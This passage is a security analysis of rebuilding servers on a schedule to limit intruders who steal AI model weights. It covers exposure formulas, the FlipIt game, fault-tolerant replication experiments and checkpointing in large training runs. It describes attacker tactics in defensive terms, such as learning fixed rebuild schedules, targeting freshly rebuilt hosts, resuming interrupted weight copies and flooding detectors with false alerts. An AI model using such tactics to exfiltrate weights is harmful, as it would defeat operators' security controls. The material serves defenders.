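NIST's 2021 requirement leaves the refresh interval blank, so each organisation has to choose its own. The choice depends mostly on what the intruder wants. Rebuilding every night can stop an intruder from copying a very large file, but it does little against one who needs ten minutes to find a password.

### How long an intruder holds a host

Suppose an operator rebuilds a host every T days, and each rebuild removes any intruder. Break-ins happen at random, at an average rate of λ per day. An intruder stays until the next rebuild, so only the first break-in after each rebuild matters.

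The chance that the host is still clean t days after a rebuild is e^(−λt), where e is a constant of about 2.718. Adding up this chance over the whole interval gives the average number of clean days between two rebuilds, (1 − e^(−λT))/λ. Dividing by T turns this into a share of the time, and the intruder has the rest:

Share of time compromised = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

With one break-in a month, λ is 1/30, and the formula gives these results:

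| Refresh interval | Share of time an intruder holds the host | Days per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.07% | 0.25 |
| 1 day | 1.65% | 6 |
| 7 days | 10.8% | 39 |
| 30 days | 36.8% | 134 |
| 90 days | 68.3% | 249 |

For short intervals, the share is close to λT/2, because a break-in falls on average halfway between two rebuilds. Halving the interval then roughly halves the share.

In the formula, λ and T appear only as a product, so halving the rate of break-ins helps exactly as much as rebuilding twice as often. Fixing flaws quickly may be cheaper than rebuilding more often, but operators can't always fix a flaw before attackers exploit it. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of Mandiant's investigations during 2025, estimates that attackers began exploiting flaws an average of seven days before the patch came out.

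The rate must also be the rate of break-ins after a rebuild, which can be much higher than the rate of first break-ins. If the operator rebuilds a host daily and an intruder repeats the original attack, getting back in ten minutes after each rebuild on average, the intruder controls the host more than 99% of the time. The table therefore applies only if the operator also fixes the weakness that let the intruder in.

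Even if intruders rarely control any one host, they may often control at least one host in a large fleet. Suppose 1,000 hosts each store a full copy of a model's weights, the operator rebuilds all of them daily, and each suffers one break-in a year on average. An intruder then controls any particular host 0.14% of the time. If the break-ins are independent, the chance that an intruder controls at least one of the 1,000 at a given moment is about 75%.

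### Can the intruder finish before the next rebuild?

An intruder who holds a host for an hour gains little if his task takes a day. Copying one terabyte of weights takes about 22.2 hours at 100 megabits per second, which is about twelve times the rate in the earlier example. If the operator rebuilds the host every 24 hours, the intruder can finish only if he breaks in during the first 1.8 hours after a rebuild.

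With one break-in a month and a thief who starts copying at once, the average wait before the first complete theft is about 31 days if the operator never rebuilds. Weekly rebuilding raises it to only 35 days, while daily rebuilding raises it to about 405. If the operator rebuilds at intervals shorter than 22 hours, the thief can never complete the copy in one visit. Most of the benefit therefore comes when the rebuilding interval is close to the time the theft takes.

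The operator can also slow the copying down. If no host can send out more than 92 megabits per second, a terabyte takes longer than a day to copy. To get the same protection from weekly rebuilding, he would have to limit each host to about 13 megabits per second.

Rebuilding a machine may not stop a thief from copying model weights if he can resume the copy on another host. The weights there are usually identical, so he only has to note how far he got and continue from that point. Rebuilding every 12 hours then forces him to make one extra break-in, which is a serious obstacle if each break-in takes him a month but a minor one if he already has access to a second host. Rebuilding doesn't help once he has the whole file.

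The security company CrowdStrike (2026) uses breakout time to measure how fast intruders move between machines. This is the period between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. In intrusions by criminals (eCrime), the average in 2025 was 29 minutes, 65% faster than in 2024, and the fastest was 27 seconds. Salivio (2026) reports in *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* that attackers in one intrusion began taking data within four minutes.

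Criminals also pass access to each other faster than they used to. One group often breaks in and hands the access to another, which carries out the main attack, such as encrypting the victim's files for ransom. According to Kutscher, the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the original break-in. A rebuild every few hours might have interrupted many hand-offs in 2022, but no rebuild schedule could do so now.

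Dwell times are much longer. The median across Mandiant's 2025 investigations was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage it was 122 days, and Kutscher gives the same median for cases of North Korean IT workers. A rebuild would not remove those workers, because their access comes with their jobs.

If an intruder breaks in at a random moment, the chance of finishing a task before the next rebuild is 1 − (task length ÷ time between rebuilds). The table applies this formula to the times above and to the roughly 13 hours that the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion needed to gain high-level access in several clusters.

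| What the intruder wants to do | Time needed | Hourly rebuild | Daily | Weekly | Every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start taking data | 4 minutes | 93% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Move to a second machine | 29 minutes | 52% | 98% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Gain high-level access in several clusters | 13 hours | 0% | 46% | 92% | 98% |
| Copy 1 TB at 100 Mbit/s from one host | 22 hours | 0% | 7% | 87% | 97% |
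| Stay on one host for 14 days | 14 days | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| Stay on one host for 122 days | 122 days | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Rebuilding on an ordinary schedule can stop intruders who want to stay on one server for months and read whatever passes through it, or who copy data slowly. But if every intruder took the average 29 minutes to reach a second machine, even hourly rebuilding would stop only about half of them from getting there, and many take less time. To prevent that, operators have to rely on other defences, such as credentials that work on only one machine.

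CrowdStrike's average is for criminals, and spies who want to avoid attention may move more slowly. The dwell times, like the BRICKSTORM average, leave out undiscovered intrusions, and a single dwell time can span several machines. Mandiant (2026) attributes much of the rise in the median to intruders on edge devices, such as remote-access gateways, so rebuilding ordinary servers weekly would not necessarily have shortened those intrusions.

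### When rebuilding a few machines at a time fails

Rebuilding a few machines at a time works as well as rebuilding them all together if the intruder stays on one host. But an intruder who spreads may be able to remain indefinitely by reaching other machines before the compromised ones are rebuilt.

A simple model gives a rough guide to when an intruder survives, though real networks are less uniform. Suppose the operator rebuilds every host once every T days and spreads the work evenly over that time. If an intruder breaks into a host at random, he keeps it for T/2 days on average. If he uses each host he holds to break into s others per day, he gains an average of sT/2 hosts from each one before it is rebuilt. When that number is below one, he loses hosts faster than he gains them and eventually has none. When it is above one, he gains hosts until he runs out of machines he can reach.

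With weekly rebuilding, an intruder holds a compromised machine for an average of T/2, or 3.5 days. Rebuilding removes the intruder only if, in that time, each compromised machine leads to fewer than one new compromise on average.

The intruder can do better by choosing hosts that the operator has just rebuilt. He can often identify them because a machine's own records show when it last started. He then has nearly the full week on each host and has to move only once in that time. He could survive indefinitely this way while holding only one host at a time, even though the operator rebuilds every machine on schedule.

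Most intruders seem able to move much faster than that. If an intruder took another host every 29 minutes, he could use each host he held to take about 174 more in 3.5 days. To reduce the number he holds, the operator would have to rebuild every host more often than every 58 minutes, or every 29 minutes if the intruder picks recently rebuilt hosts. This exaggerates the problem, because breakout time measures only the first move and later moves may be harder. But an intruder a hundred times slower would still survive weekly rebuilding.

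The 2021 NIST guidance advises refreshing often enough to prevent an attack from spreading. In this model, the interval between refreshes must be shorter than twice the time an intruder needs to take over another host. The operator can meet this condition by refreshing more often or by slowing the intruder, for example by blocking connections between hosts unless their work requires them.

If the operator instead rebuilds every host at once, shutting them all down before starting the first clean one, the intruder has no clean host to move to and no compromised one to attack from. He has to break in from outside again, which usually takes longer than moving between machines on the same network. Between rebuilds, however, he can still spread to every host he can reach, so rebuilding the whole fleet every Sunday doesn't stop a theft that starts on Monday and ends on Tuesday.

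Rebuilding also takes a service offline unless the operator has spare machines, and it stops any training run in progress. A compromise is to divide the hosts into groups that cannot connect to each other and rebuild one whole group at a time. This is only as effective as the separation between the groups. At Hugging Face, one shared credential had administrator rights on several clusters, so an intruder with that credential could have re-entered a group as soon as the operator had rebuilt it.

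### The FlipIt game

The calculations so far treat break-ins as random events, like hardware failures. A real intruder can choose when to attack, and the best time depends on when the operator rebuilds. Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) studied this as a game between an attacker and a defender in *FlipIt*. They wrote the paper at the security company RSA and at MIT, after intruders had broken into RSA.

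The two players compete for one resource, such as a server, a password or a whole network. Either player can move at any time, and a move always gives him control. For a server, the attacker moves by breaking in and the defender moves by rebuilding. Each move has a cost, so neither player wants to move constantly. A player finds out who had control only when he moves. In the basic game, each player's score is the share of time he has control minus the average cost of his moves.

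The penalty for each move is measured in control time. In one example from van Dijk and colleagues, each player has a button, and pressing it loses him the equivalent of one second of control. A player who presses it while already in control wastes the move.

Suppose the defender rebuilds a server α₀ times a day and the attacker breaks in less often, α₁ times a day. Both act at regular intervals, and neither knows the other's timing. The chance that a break-in falls between two consecutive rebuilds is α₁/α₀. Such a break-in comes, on average, halfway through the interval, so the attacker holds the server for the remaining half. Overall, he holds it for a fraction α₁/(2α₀) of the time.

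With weekly rebuilds and a break-in every 30 days, this comes to 11.7%. The earlier formula gave 10.8%, which is lower because random break-ins sometimes happen twice in the same week, and the second gains the intruder nothing.

If the attacker moves more often than the defender, the defender controls the machine for a fraction α₀/(2α₁) of the time. A defender who rebuilds weekly against an attacker who breaks in daily has control 7% of the time.

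More frequent rebuilding reduces the attacker's share of control but does more harm to the business, and the game also gives the interval that best balances the two. If each rebuild does as much harm as k₀ days of intrusion and the attacker breaks in every D days, the defender's best interval is √(2k₀D). For example, if a rebuild does as much harm as two hours of intrusion, k₀ is 1/12 of a day. With a break-in every 30 days, the best interval is then about 2.2 days. If each rebuild did four times as much harm, the best interval would be twice as long.

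A defender who rebuilds a machine often enough can also make the attacker give up. Suppose a break-in is worthwhile to the attacker only if it gives him more than ten days of control. If the defender rebuilds at regular intervals of less than 20 days, an attacker who doesn't know the timing gets less than ten days of control per break-in on average, so his best choice is to stop.

van Dijk and colleagues conclude that defenders should make their own moves cheap, and they see virtual machines as a promising way to do this. A virtual machine is much less trouble to refresh than a physical host, so the operator can afford to do it more often. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) apply lessons from the game to refreshing virtual machines, as well as to changing passwords and replacing cryptographic keys.

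But FlipIt is a poor model for the theft of weights. Its attacker gains a little from every hour of control, and van Dijk and colleagues distinguish this from an attacker with a one-time mission. Someone who has copied a model's weights keeps them however often the operator rebuilds afterwards. An attacker who needs only one successful visit may also put far more resources into it than any length of time on the server would otherwise justify. The game is much better suited to an intruder who wants to read each new version of a company's research.

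### Fixed and random schedules

A regular schedule works well only while the attacker doesn't know it. Suppose an operator rebuilds a server every Sunday at midnight. An intruder who loses access at that time two weeks in a row can guess the schedule. He can then break in again five minutes after each rebuild and keep control of the server for almost the whole week.

In the version of FlipIt that covers this case, the attacker learns the time of the defender's last move whenever he makes a move. Van Dijk and colleagues think this is realistic, because an attacker can keep testing a stolen password and see when it stops working. If the defender rebuilds on a regular schedule, the attacker does best to break in immediately after each rebuild. The defender then pays for every rebuild and gets almost nothing, unless he rebuilds so often that controlling the machine for a full interval is worth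 less to the attacker than a break-in costs. For the attacker in the earlier example, the interval would have to be under 10 days instead of under 20.

Random intervals remove this advantage. Van Dijk and colleagues analyse an exponential schedule, in which the chance of a rebuild in the next minute is the same no matter when the last one happened. Knowing the time of the last rebuild therefore doesn't help the attacker predict the next. The attacker's best response is to break in at regular intervals, or not to attack at all if rebuilds are frequent enough. An operator can approximate this schedule with a program that has a 1 in 168 chance of rebuilding the host each hour, which averages one rebuild a week.

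If the attacker breaks in every D days and the defender rebuilds at random, λ times a day on average, the attacker's share is (1 − e^(−λD))/(λD). This is the earlier exposure formula with the roles exchanged. The results below are for an attacker and a defender who each move once a week on average.

| Rebuild schedule | Attacker's share if he doesn't know when rebuilds happen | Attacker's share if he learns when the last one happened |
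|---|---|---|
| Exactly every 7 days | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| At random, 7 days apart on average | 63% | 63% |

The random schedule does 13 percentage points worse than the regular one against an attacker who knows nothing, but about 37 points better against one who has learned the schedule. Van Dijk and colleagues prove more generally that if neither player can learn the other's timing, regular moves beat any random schedule that has the same average rate and draws each interval independently. Operators should probably still use a random schedule against a skilled intruder, because he can learn a weekly one just by losing access a few times.

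Purely random intervals between rebuilds have two practical faults. Some are very long: if the average is one week, about 5% last more than three weeks. Others are so short that the second rebuild is almost wasted, because intruders have had little time to break in since the first.

To avoid short intervals, the defender can wait a fixed time after each rebuild before the random part begins. Van Dijk and colleagues simulated this against an attacker who learns the time of the last move. The fixed wait raised the defender's score by between 15% and 140% compared with purely random intervals, depending on the costs. When a break-in cost twice as much as a rebuild, the score rose from 0.50 to 0.72. The defender then rebuilt about every 18 units of time instead of every 10, and the attacker's best choice was still not to play. They searched for good settings by trial and did not establish which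 random schedule is best.

An operator can set a maximum to prevent very long intervals between rebuilds. This makes rebuilds somewhat more predictable to an attacker, who knows that a host near the maximum will soon be rebuilt and that one just rebuilt may last a while. If the maximum is several times the average interval, few hosts reach it, so the attacker gains little.

Rebuilding hosts at random intervals doesn't stop an intruder from spreading, so the operator still has to keep him from reaching other machines. On an exponential schedule, the expected time until a host's next rebuild is always the average interval, T, however recently it was rebuilt. The intruder no longer gains by choosing recently rebuilt hosts, but if he chooses at random, he has T left on average instead of the T/2 he would have with fixed intervals.

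NIST's 2021 standard recommends unpredictability in a separate requirement, 3.13.2e. It suggests making changes at seemingly random times, for example by randomly shortening how long credentials stay valid. An organisation could meet both requirements with one schedule by rebuilding machines at unpredictable times.

### What the models assume

In both the exposure formula and basic FlipIt, every rebuild removes the intruder. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest a variant in which a move works only some of the time. If each rebuild had an independent 50% chance of removing the intruder, his average stay after a break-in would be one and a half intervals instead of half an interval. But failures are rarely independent. If the intruder is in firmware that the rebuild doesn't touch, he survives every time, and rebuilding more often makes no difference.

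The calculation for 1,000 hosts also treats break-ins as independent. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (Hammar and Stadler, 2024) makes the same assumption because it supposes that the machines run different software in different places. Hosts built from one image don't meet that condition because they share weaknesses. The average share of compromised hosts might be the same, but the operator would see long quiet periods and then lose many hosts at once.

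Basic FlipIt also has only one resource. *FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, 2014) extends it to several, because real systems usually have more than one that an attacker can target. If an operator treats his whole network as one resource, a full move means cleaning up everything, including patching and changing passwords, so rebuilding only the servers is less than a full move.

The hardest assumption to meet is that the players know both sides' costs. An operator can measure what a rebuild costs him but can only guess what a break-in costs a foreign intelligence service. He doesn't know the break-in rate either, because some intrusions go unnoticed, which is the reason for rebuilding on a schedule. Hammar and Stadler criticise fixed schedules as inefficient and use alerts to decide when to rebuild, though they also keep a maximum interval between rebuilds.

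Without a reliable break-in rate, operators can base the rebuild interval on how long an intruder would need to copy the weights. They can limit how fast each host sends data out, then divide the size of the weights by that limit to get the copying time from one host. If that is 22 hours, rebuilding every 12 hours forces a thief to break in at least twice, whatever the break-in rate. Operators who can't rebuild that often can lower the limit until copying takes longer than the interval they can manage.

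## What have experiments shown about rebuilding on a schedule?

The calculations so far assume that the operator already knows how much time and resources a rebuild takes. Researchers have measured this on small test systems since at least 2000, and some have also attacked those systems to see how much scheduled rebuilding helps.

### Copies that take turns to restart

Castro and Liskov (2000) built a system at MIT that they describe in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* as the first of its kind. It runs a service on several machines, each of which keeps a full copy of the service's data and carries out the same requests in the same order. An intruder who controls one machine can make it stop answering or give false answers, which engineers call a Byzantine fault.

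The system needs 3f + 1 copies to tolerate f compromised ones. Up to f copies may never answer, so the system must be able to act on 2f + 1 replies. Up to f of those may be false, which leaves at least f + 1 correct replies, a majority. A client accepts an answer once f + 1 copies have sent it, because at least one of them must be uncompromised.

Castro and Liskov's system works correctly if fewer than a third of its copies are compromised, so four copies can tolerate one compromised copy. In earlier systems this limit applied to the system's whole life, so an intruder could take one copy in January and defeat the system by taking another in June. Castro and Liskov restart every copy at regular intervals, whether or not anything seems wrong, so the limit applies only within a window of a few minutes. The system can survive any number of break-ins over the years if fewer than a third of the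 copies are compromised within the same window.

Scheduled rebuilding makes a large difference if break-ins are independent. Suppose intruders break into each of four copies once a month on average. Without recovery, they break into a second copy after about 17.5 days. With a ten-minute window, they have to break into two copies within ten minutes of each other, which would happen by chance about once in 30 years. But break-ins to identical copies are not independent. Tanha, Hashim and colleagues (2012) call this problem fate sharing in *Highly Available Smart Grid Control Centers through Intrusion Tolerance*, a design study for power grids, and recommend running different operating systems.

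In Castro and Liskov's design, a timer that an intruder can't change over the network interrupts each machine and starts a small recovery program from read-only memory. The machine compares its data with the copies on the other machines, keeps what is current and correct, and fetches the rest. A security chip holds the machine's private key, so an intruder can use the key while on the machine but can't copy it. The machines also replace the keys for their everyday messages as often as once a minute, so a stolen one soon stops working. The read-only memory can be part of the motherboard's firmware chip, so the design only works if the intruder hasn't altered the firmware.

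Castro and Liskov achieved windows of between 1.5 and 10 minutes, at a cost of between 2% and 27% of performance.

That is a small sacrifice for correct answers, but the design doesn't keep data secret. Every copy holds all the data, so a thief needs only one. If a developer ran a model this way, thieves could steal the weights from four places instead of one. Hammar and Stadler acknowledge that their system has the same weakness and would need extra cryptography and firewalls to protect secrets.

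### Moving the service to a clean machine

Restarting a copy can stop the service. Suppose a system has four copies and needs replies from three to continue. If one copy is compromised and doesn't answer, restarting another leaves only two that can reply. In *Proactive Service Migration for Long-Running Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems*, Zhao (2008) put a typical restart at more than 30 seconds.

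Zhao also gives a formula for the time lost. The system restarts its four copies one after another, and the compromised copy is equally likely to be in any position. The service halts during each restart before the compromised copy's turn, for an average of 1.5 restarts. With a 210-second window, the service is available about 71% of the time if each recovery takes 40 seconds, and about 93% if each takes 10 seconds.

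To make recoveries that short, Zhao keeps a pool of clean machines on standby and cleans the others after they have left service. At intervals, the active machines agree on which f of them to retire and pass the service's data to the f most recently cleaned standby machines. The retired machines can then take as long as they need to restart or receive a clean hard drive. This also addresses another weakness of the older design, that a restart alone may not repair a compromised machine.

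Zhao tested this with four active and four standby machines and a window of 70 seconds. Throughput fell by 10% or less when the service had under a megabyte of data. With five megabytes and eight clients, a single move took more than the ten seconds Zhao had allowed for it. The network ran at 100 megabits per second. Copying a terabyte of model weights at that speed would take about 22 hours, so an AI service could use this method only if the standby machines had already loaded the model. The tests didn't include an intruder, since the only faulty copy was one that had crashed. Zhao left the trusted manager, which inspects and cleans the machines, for later work.

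### Rotating web servers

Self-cleansing intrusion tolerance (SCIT), developed at George Mason University, is simpler because the servers don't vote on answers. *SCIT Based Moving Target Defense Reduces and Shifts Attack Surface* (Nagarajan and Sood, 2014) gives an example with eight virtual servers. Five answer requests while SCIT wipes the other three and loads a clean image. Each server has an exposure time, the longest it may stay connected to the internet, after which another server replaces it. Without voting, a compromised server can give false answers until it is replaced.

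The exposure time largely decides whether SCIT is useful. In one test, the researchers attacked a deliberately vulnerable web server with ready-made tools. Each rotation took 44 seconds. If it interrupted the attacker while he was guessing passwords, he had to find the new server and start guessing again, which took him 166 seconds. Nagarajan and Sood present this as a good exchange for the defender, although the defender has to keep rotating servers even when no one is attacking. An intruder who could always get back in after 166 seconds would control a server with a four-hour exposure time for almost 99% of the time, but with an exposure time of one minute he would never finish the attack.

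Bangalore and Sood (2009) report exposure times of less than a minute in *Securing web servers using self-cleansing intrusion tolerance (SCIT)*, and responses slowed only slightly in their load tests. Such short times suit web pages, which a server delivers quickly. Sood (2010) says operators must know beforehand, among other things, how long their longest transaction takes, because a server that goes offline mid-job loses that job.

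In a separate test with a four-hour exposure time, Nagarajan and Sood counted the components of a web server that an attacker might use, such as processes and open ports. The count rose from 1,537 on a clean server to 1,565 after four hours of ordinary use and 1,699 after 32 days. The number of security weaknesses, such as files with loose permissions, had risen by six after four hours and by 68 after 32 days. This is good evidence that servers become less secure with use and that a rebuild reverses the change. But nobody attacked the server, so the test provides no evidence about intruders, and it ran on a single computer with a home edition of Windows.

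In a university press release, *New intrusion tolerance software fortifies server secrurity* (2008), Sood makes the stronger claim that cleansing limits how much intruders can steal, because they copy data slowly to avoid detection and every cleansing interrupts them. That limit is much weaker if the thief can resume an interrupted copy, as is possible with model weights. Sood was connected with SCIT Labs, so these results would carry more weight if somebody else had repeated them.

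### Replacing a whole system piece by piece

Bardas, Sundaramurthy and colleagues (2017) tested rebuilding on a system more like a real business's, a complete website with databases. Their software, *MTD CBITS*, replaces the website's virtual machines while customers are using it. It starts and configures a new machine, switches the machines that depend on the old one over to the new one, and then deletes the old one. The new machine can have a different network address and different passwords, so some of what an intruder has learned or stolen becomes useless.

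Researchers built an online shop on a 14-machine cloud and sent it 150,000 requests, repeating each test 20 times. Each run with a replacement included only one.

| What they replaced | Average time for all requests | Average failed requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 min 48 s | 0 |
| One web application server | 15 min 17 s | 1.5 |
| All web application servers | 15 min 16 s | 43 |
| One secondary database | 15 min 31 s | 588 |
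| All secondary databases | 15 min 55 s | 914 |

Bardas and colleagues conclude that the effect on performance is negligible because the differences are generally not statistically significant. This conclusion is fair for the web servers. But replacing the databases made the shop 7.5% slower, and running times varied so much between tests that 20 repetitions could easily be too few to detect an effect of this size. Failed requests also rose from none to 914, or 0.6% of the total, mainly while other machines were connecting to the new databases. Some shops would accept this failure rate, but a bank might not.

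They also tested a copy of Wikipedia with recorded visitor traffic from 2007. Replacing all three of its web servers caused about three extra errors in roughly 4,150 requests. In one run with a single replacement, though, successful responses fell to 608, compared with an average of 855 in the other nine runs.

To estimate the security benefit, Bardas and colleagues calculated how often replacements would interrupt an attacker who has to pass through three parts of the shop to reach his target. With one part replaced every 10 minutes and the other two every 11, he never gets more than 10 minutes without interruption. If all three cycles start together, 407 replacements a day interrupt him only 262 times, because two replacements in the same minute set him back only once. If the operator staggers the cycles, the same 407 replacements interrupt him 381 times.

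Nobody tested these figures by attacking the shop. They also assume faster replacement than the performance tests reached. Replacing all the secondary databases every 11 minutes under the same load would cause about 0.9% of requests to fail. The study does not cover an intruder who returns through reattached data or attacks the controller that carries out the replacements.

### Schedules compared with alarms

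All these systems rebuild machines with or without any sign of an intruder. Hammar and Stadler instead tested rebuilding a machine when an intruder has probably reached it. Their system, TOLERANCE, runs several copies of a web service that vote on answers. It needs fewer copies than Castro and Liskov's because Hammar and Stadler assume that an intruder can't reach part of each machine. It needs 2f + 1 + k copies to tolerate f compromised copies while k others are recovering. The extra k copies prevent the stoppages that Zhao calculated.

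Each machine has an intrusion detector and a controller. Every minute, the controller uses the detector's alerts to update its estimate of the probability that an intruder has compromised the local copy. Suppose the estimate is 10%, and then a burst of alerts arrives that is nine times as likely on a compromised copy as on a healthy one. The odds of compromise rise from 1:9 to 1:1, so the estimate rises to 50%. If the burst were only twice as likely on a compromised copy, the estimate would rise to 18%.

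The controller replaces the copy when the estimated probability of compromise passes a threshold. Hammar and Stadler prove that, under assumptions they consider realistic, no other kind of rule does better. The threshold depends on when the next scheduled recovery is due. In their tests, a minute of compromise counted as twice as bad as a recovery, so just before a scheduled recovery, acting early is worthwhile only if the probability is above 50%. Earlier in the interval, a lower probability is enough, because an intruder left alone could stay much longer.

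Hammar and Stadler ran TOLERANCE on 13 physical servers. The copies ran in containers of ten types, each with known flaws or weak passwords. An automated attacker scanned them and broke in by guessing passwords or using published exploits. Once inside, it randomly behaved normally, sent no messages or sent random ones. Simulated users produced ordinary traffic, so the detector also raised false alerts. When a controller replaced a copy, the new container's type was chosen at random.

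They compared TOLERANCE with three simpler strategies. One never recovers a copy. The periodic strategy recovers every copy at fixed intervals, and the periodic-adaptive strategy also adds a new machine when alerts reach twice their usual level. They repeated each test with 20 random seeds, meaning 20 different sequences of chance events. These are the averages for systems that started with three copies:

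| Strategy | Scheduled interval | Time the service was available | Average time from break-in to recovery | Share of time each copy spent recovering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | None | 8% | Never recovered | 0% |
| Periodic | 25 minutes | 93% | 8.6 minutes | 4% |
| Periodic-adaptive | 25 minutes | 94% | 6.6 minutes | 3% |
| Periodic | 15 minutes | 97% | 6.1 minutes | 6.5% |
| Periodic-adaptive | 15 minutes | 95% | 5.4 minutes | 5% |
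| TOLERANCE | 15 minutes, 25 minutes or none | 99% | 1.4 minutes | 9% |

The system counted as available while the number of compromised or crashed copies stayed within the limit. The largest gain came from having any recovery at all. Nine copies without recovery were available only 17% of the time, far less than three copies on a simple schedule. Using alarms raised availability by only two percentage points over the 15-minute schedule, and by less with more copies. Alarms had a much larger effect on how long intruders stayed, which matters more when the aim is to prevent theft.

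Part of TOLERANCE's advantage came from recovering copies more often than either schedule in the table. A fixed schedule with the same number of recoveries would replace each copy about every 11 minutes, so an intruder would stay for five or six minutes on average, still about four times as long as under TOLERANCE.

The test conditions favoured the detector. Hammar and Stadler measured the alerts during attacks on these same containers, using 25,000 samples, and gave the results to the controllers. Password guessing and network scans also set off many alerts. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password might cause no unusual alerts, and a controller that relied only on alerts would then leave the intruder in place indefinitely.

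The controllers also used an assumed 10% chance that a copy would be compromised in any given minute. The real rate in the test was probably lower, because at 10% a 15-minute schedule should have kept the service available only about half the time, and it was available 97% of the time. If so, many of TOLERANCE's recoveries replaced healthy copies.

Break-ins are much rarer on a real server. If one happens each month, the chance of a break-in in any given minute is about 1 in 43,000, and the burst of alerts in the earlier example would raise it only to about 1 in 4,800. Five such bursts in a row would raise it above 50%, but only if each were independent evidence, and one misbehaving program could cause all five.

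Hammar and Stadler also warn that an attacker could flood TOLERANCE with false alerts to trigger unnecessary recoveries. They say that analysing this requires a model in which the attacker responds to the defender's strategy. Hammar (2024) takes this approach in his doctoral thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, which recasts TOLERANCE as a game.

Rebuilding in response to an alarm is most useful when intrusions leave obvious traces, rebuilding takes a lot of time or resources, and the detector has a good model of normal traffic. Rebuilding on a schedule works better against an intruder who leaves few traces. Operators can use both, as Hammar and Stadler's design allows.

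### From test systems to real clusters

The TOLERANCE experiment is the most informative of these because it used actual break-ins, but its attacker was a script that didn't learn from being removed. A human attacker who had lost access twice could work out a fixed schedule, as in the FlipIt game. He could also attack the part of each machine that TOLERANCE assumes is safe. In the test, only a container separated the intruder from the controller, and a flaw such as Copy Fail would have let the intruder reach the controller.

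A red team, a group of experts the owner asks to attack a system as real intruders would, can try both. Hammar and Stadler list more than a dozen designs that use periodic recovery and could be tested this way, including Spire, a control system for power grids.

Comparing organisations that rebuild on a schedule with those that don't would be more directly useful to an operator, but the results would be hard to interpret. An organisation disciplined enough to rebuild its servers every week probably also patches them sooner and keeps better track of its passwords. Counting discovered intrusions would also mislead, because a rebuild can remove an intruder before anyone notices, so the organisation would report fewer break-ins even if it had suffered just as many. A fairer test would be to rebuild a random half of one organisation's servers more often and look for the same signs of intrusion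 on both halves.

The recoveries in these experiments also don't rewrite firmware. Zhao's cleaning can include a new hard drive, and SCIT, *MTD CBITS* and TOLERANCE replace virtual machines or containers. New passwords and message keys help against stolen credentials only for the machines that the system replaces, so they don't help when an attacker has cluster-wide credentials like those stolen at Hugging Face.

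The services in these tests also made it easy to replace a machine. Zhao's servers repeated messages back to the client, and TOLERANCE's web service could only read or change a stored value. When one machine was removed, the others could keep working, and its replacement had little data to load. Machines that train a large AI model depend on each other much more closely, so removing one can stop all the others.

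## How can machines be rebuilt during a training run that lasts weeks?

A training run usually stops when it loses a single server, because the others can't finish the current training step without it. The servers hold the model in memory. In each step, every GPU calculates from its own small portion of the training data how the model's weights should change. The GPUs then combine their results, update the weights and start the next step together.

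The software that passes data between GPUs usually needs a full list of its members when it starts, so if the operator replaces one server, all the GPUs have to reconnect. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at Meta in which this took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. A training step in those tests took about 20 seconds.

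Erasing a server also destroys part of the training run's state. The optimizer, the method that updates the model's weights after each step, keeps running figures for every weight. With Adam, a common optimizer, these figures take six times as much GPU memory as the weights, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Before rebuilding a server, an operator needs a copy of the server's share of the weights and these figures stored elsewhere.

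### Saving the run's state

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a training run's state from which the run can resume. It contains the model's weights, the optimizer's state and the run's position in the training data. When a server fails, the operator typically replaces it, loads the latest checkpoint onto every server, and repeats the training steps run since that checkpoint was saved.

If he saves checkpoints too often, the run spends its time saving. If he saves them too rarely, each failure destroys hours of work. Young published a rule for the best spacing in 1974, and Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, give a short derivation. Suppose a save stops the run for C seconds, failures come every μ seconds on average, and the operator saves every T seconds. Saving then takes up a share C/T of the time. A failure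 falls on average halfway between two checkpoints and destroys T/2 seconds of work, so failures take up a share T/(2μ). The total is smallest when the two shares are equal:

T = √(2Cμ)

The defender's best rebuild interval in the FlipIt game has the same form, because it also balances a fixed loss from each rebuild against a loss that grows with the time between rebuilds.

In one of ByteDance's tests, a standard method stopped training for about 13 seconds to save a model with 256 billion parameters on 16,384 GPUs. With a failure every three hours, the best interval between checkpoints under the rule is about nine minutes, and saving and redoing lost work together take about 5% of the time. ByteDance's own method, part of its ByteRobust system, copies the state in the background, so it stopped training for only 0.02 seconds. With that shorter pause, the best interval is about 21 seconds,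 or roughly one training step.

Young's rule ignores the time it takes to recover from a failure. Daly later added this time to μ, while *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) derives a formula that subtracts it. If a save takes 13 seconds, recovery takes ten minutes and a failure occurs every three hours, the choice hardly matters, because all three formulas give an interval of 8.5 to 9.5 minutes between saves. With a failure every 18 minutes, the intervals range from under two minutes to nearly four. All three formulas are approximations that assume failures are rare, so they become less reliable as a run uses more machines and fails more often.

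A planned stop sets a training run back less than a failure does, because the operator can save a checkpoint immediately beforehand. The run loses the time it is stopped but doesn't have to repeat any steps. A stop to rebuild servers is always planned, unless the operator rebuilds them during a stop that a failure has already caused.

### How often large runs already stop

Large training runs already stop so often that an operator may not need to add many stops for security. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of a run on 16,384 GPUs. Of these, 47 were planned, for work such as firmware upgrades and changes to the training data. Meta attributed about 78% of the other 419, which were unexpected, to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training and needed significant manual intervention only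 three times.

More recent runs vary widely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 103 recoveries in a 21.9-day run. The table assumes that each server has eight GPUs and that ByteDance's run lasted 90 days.

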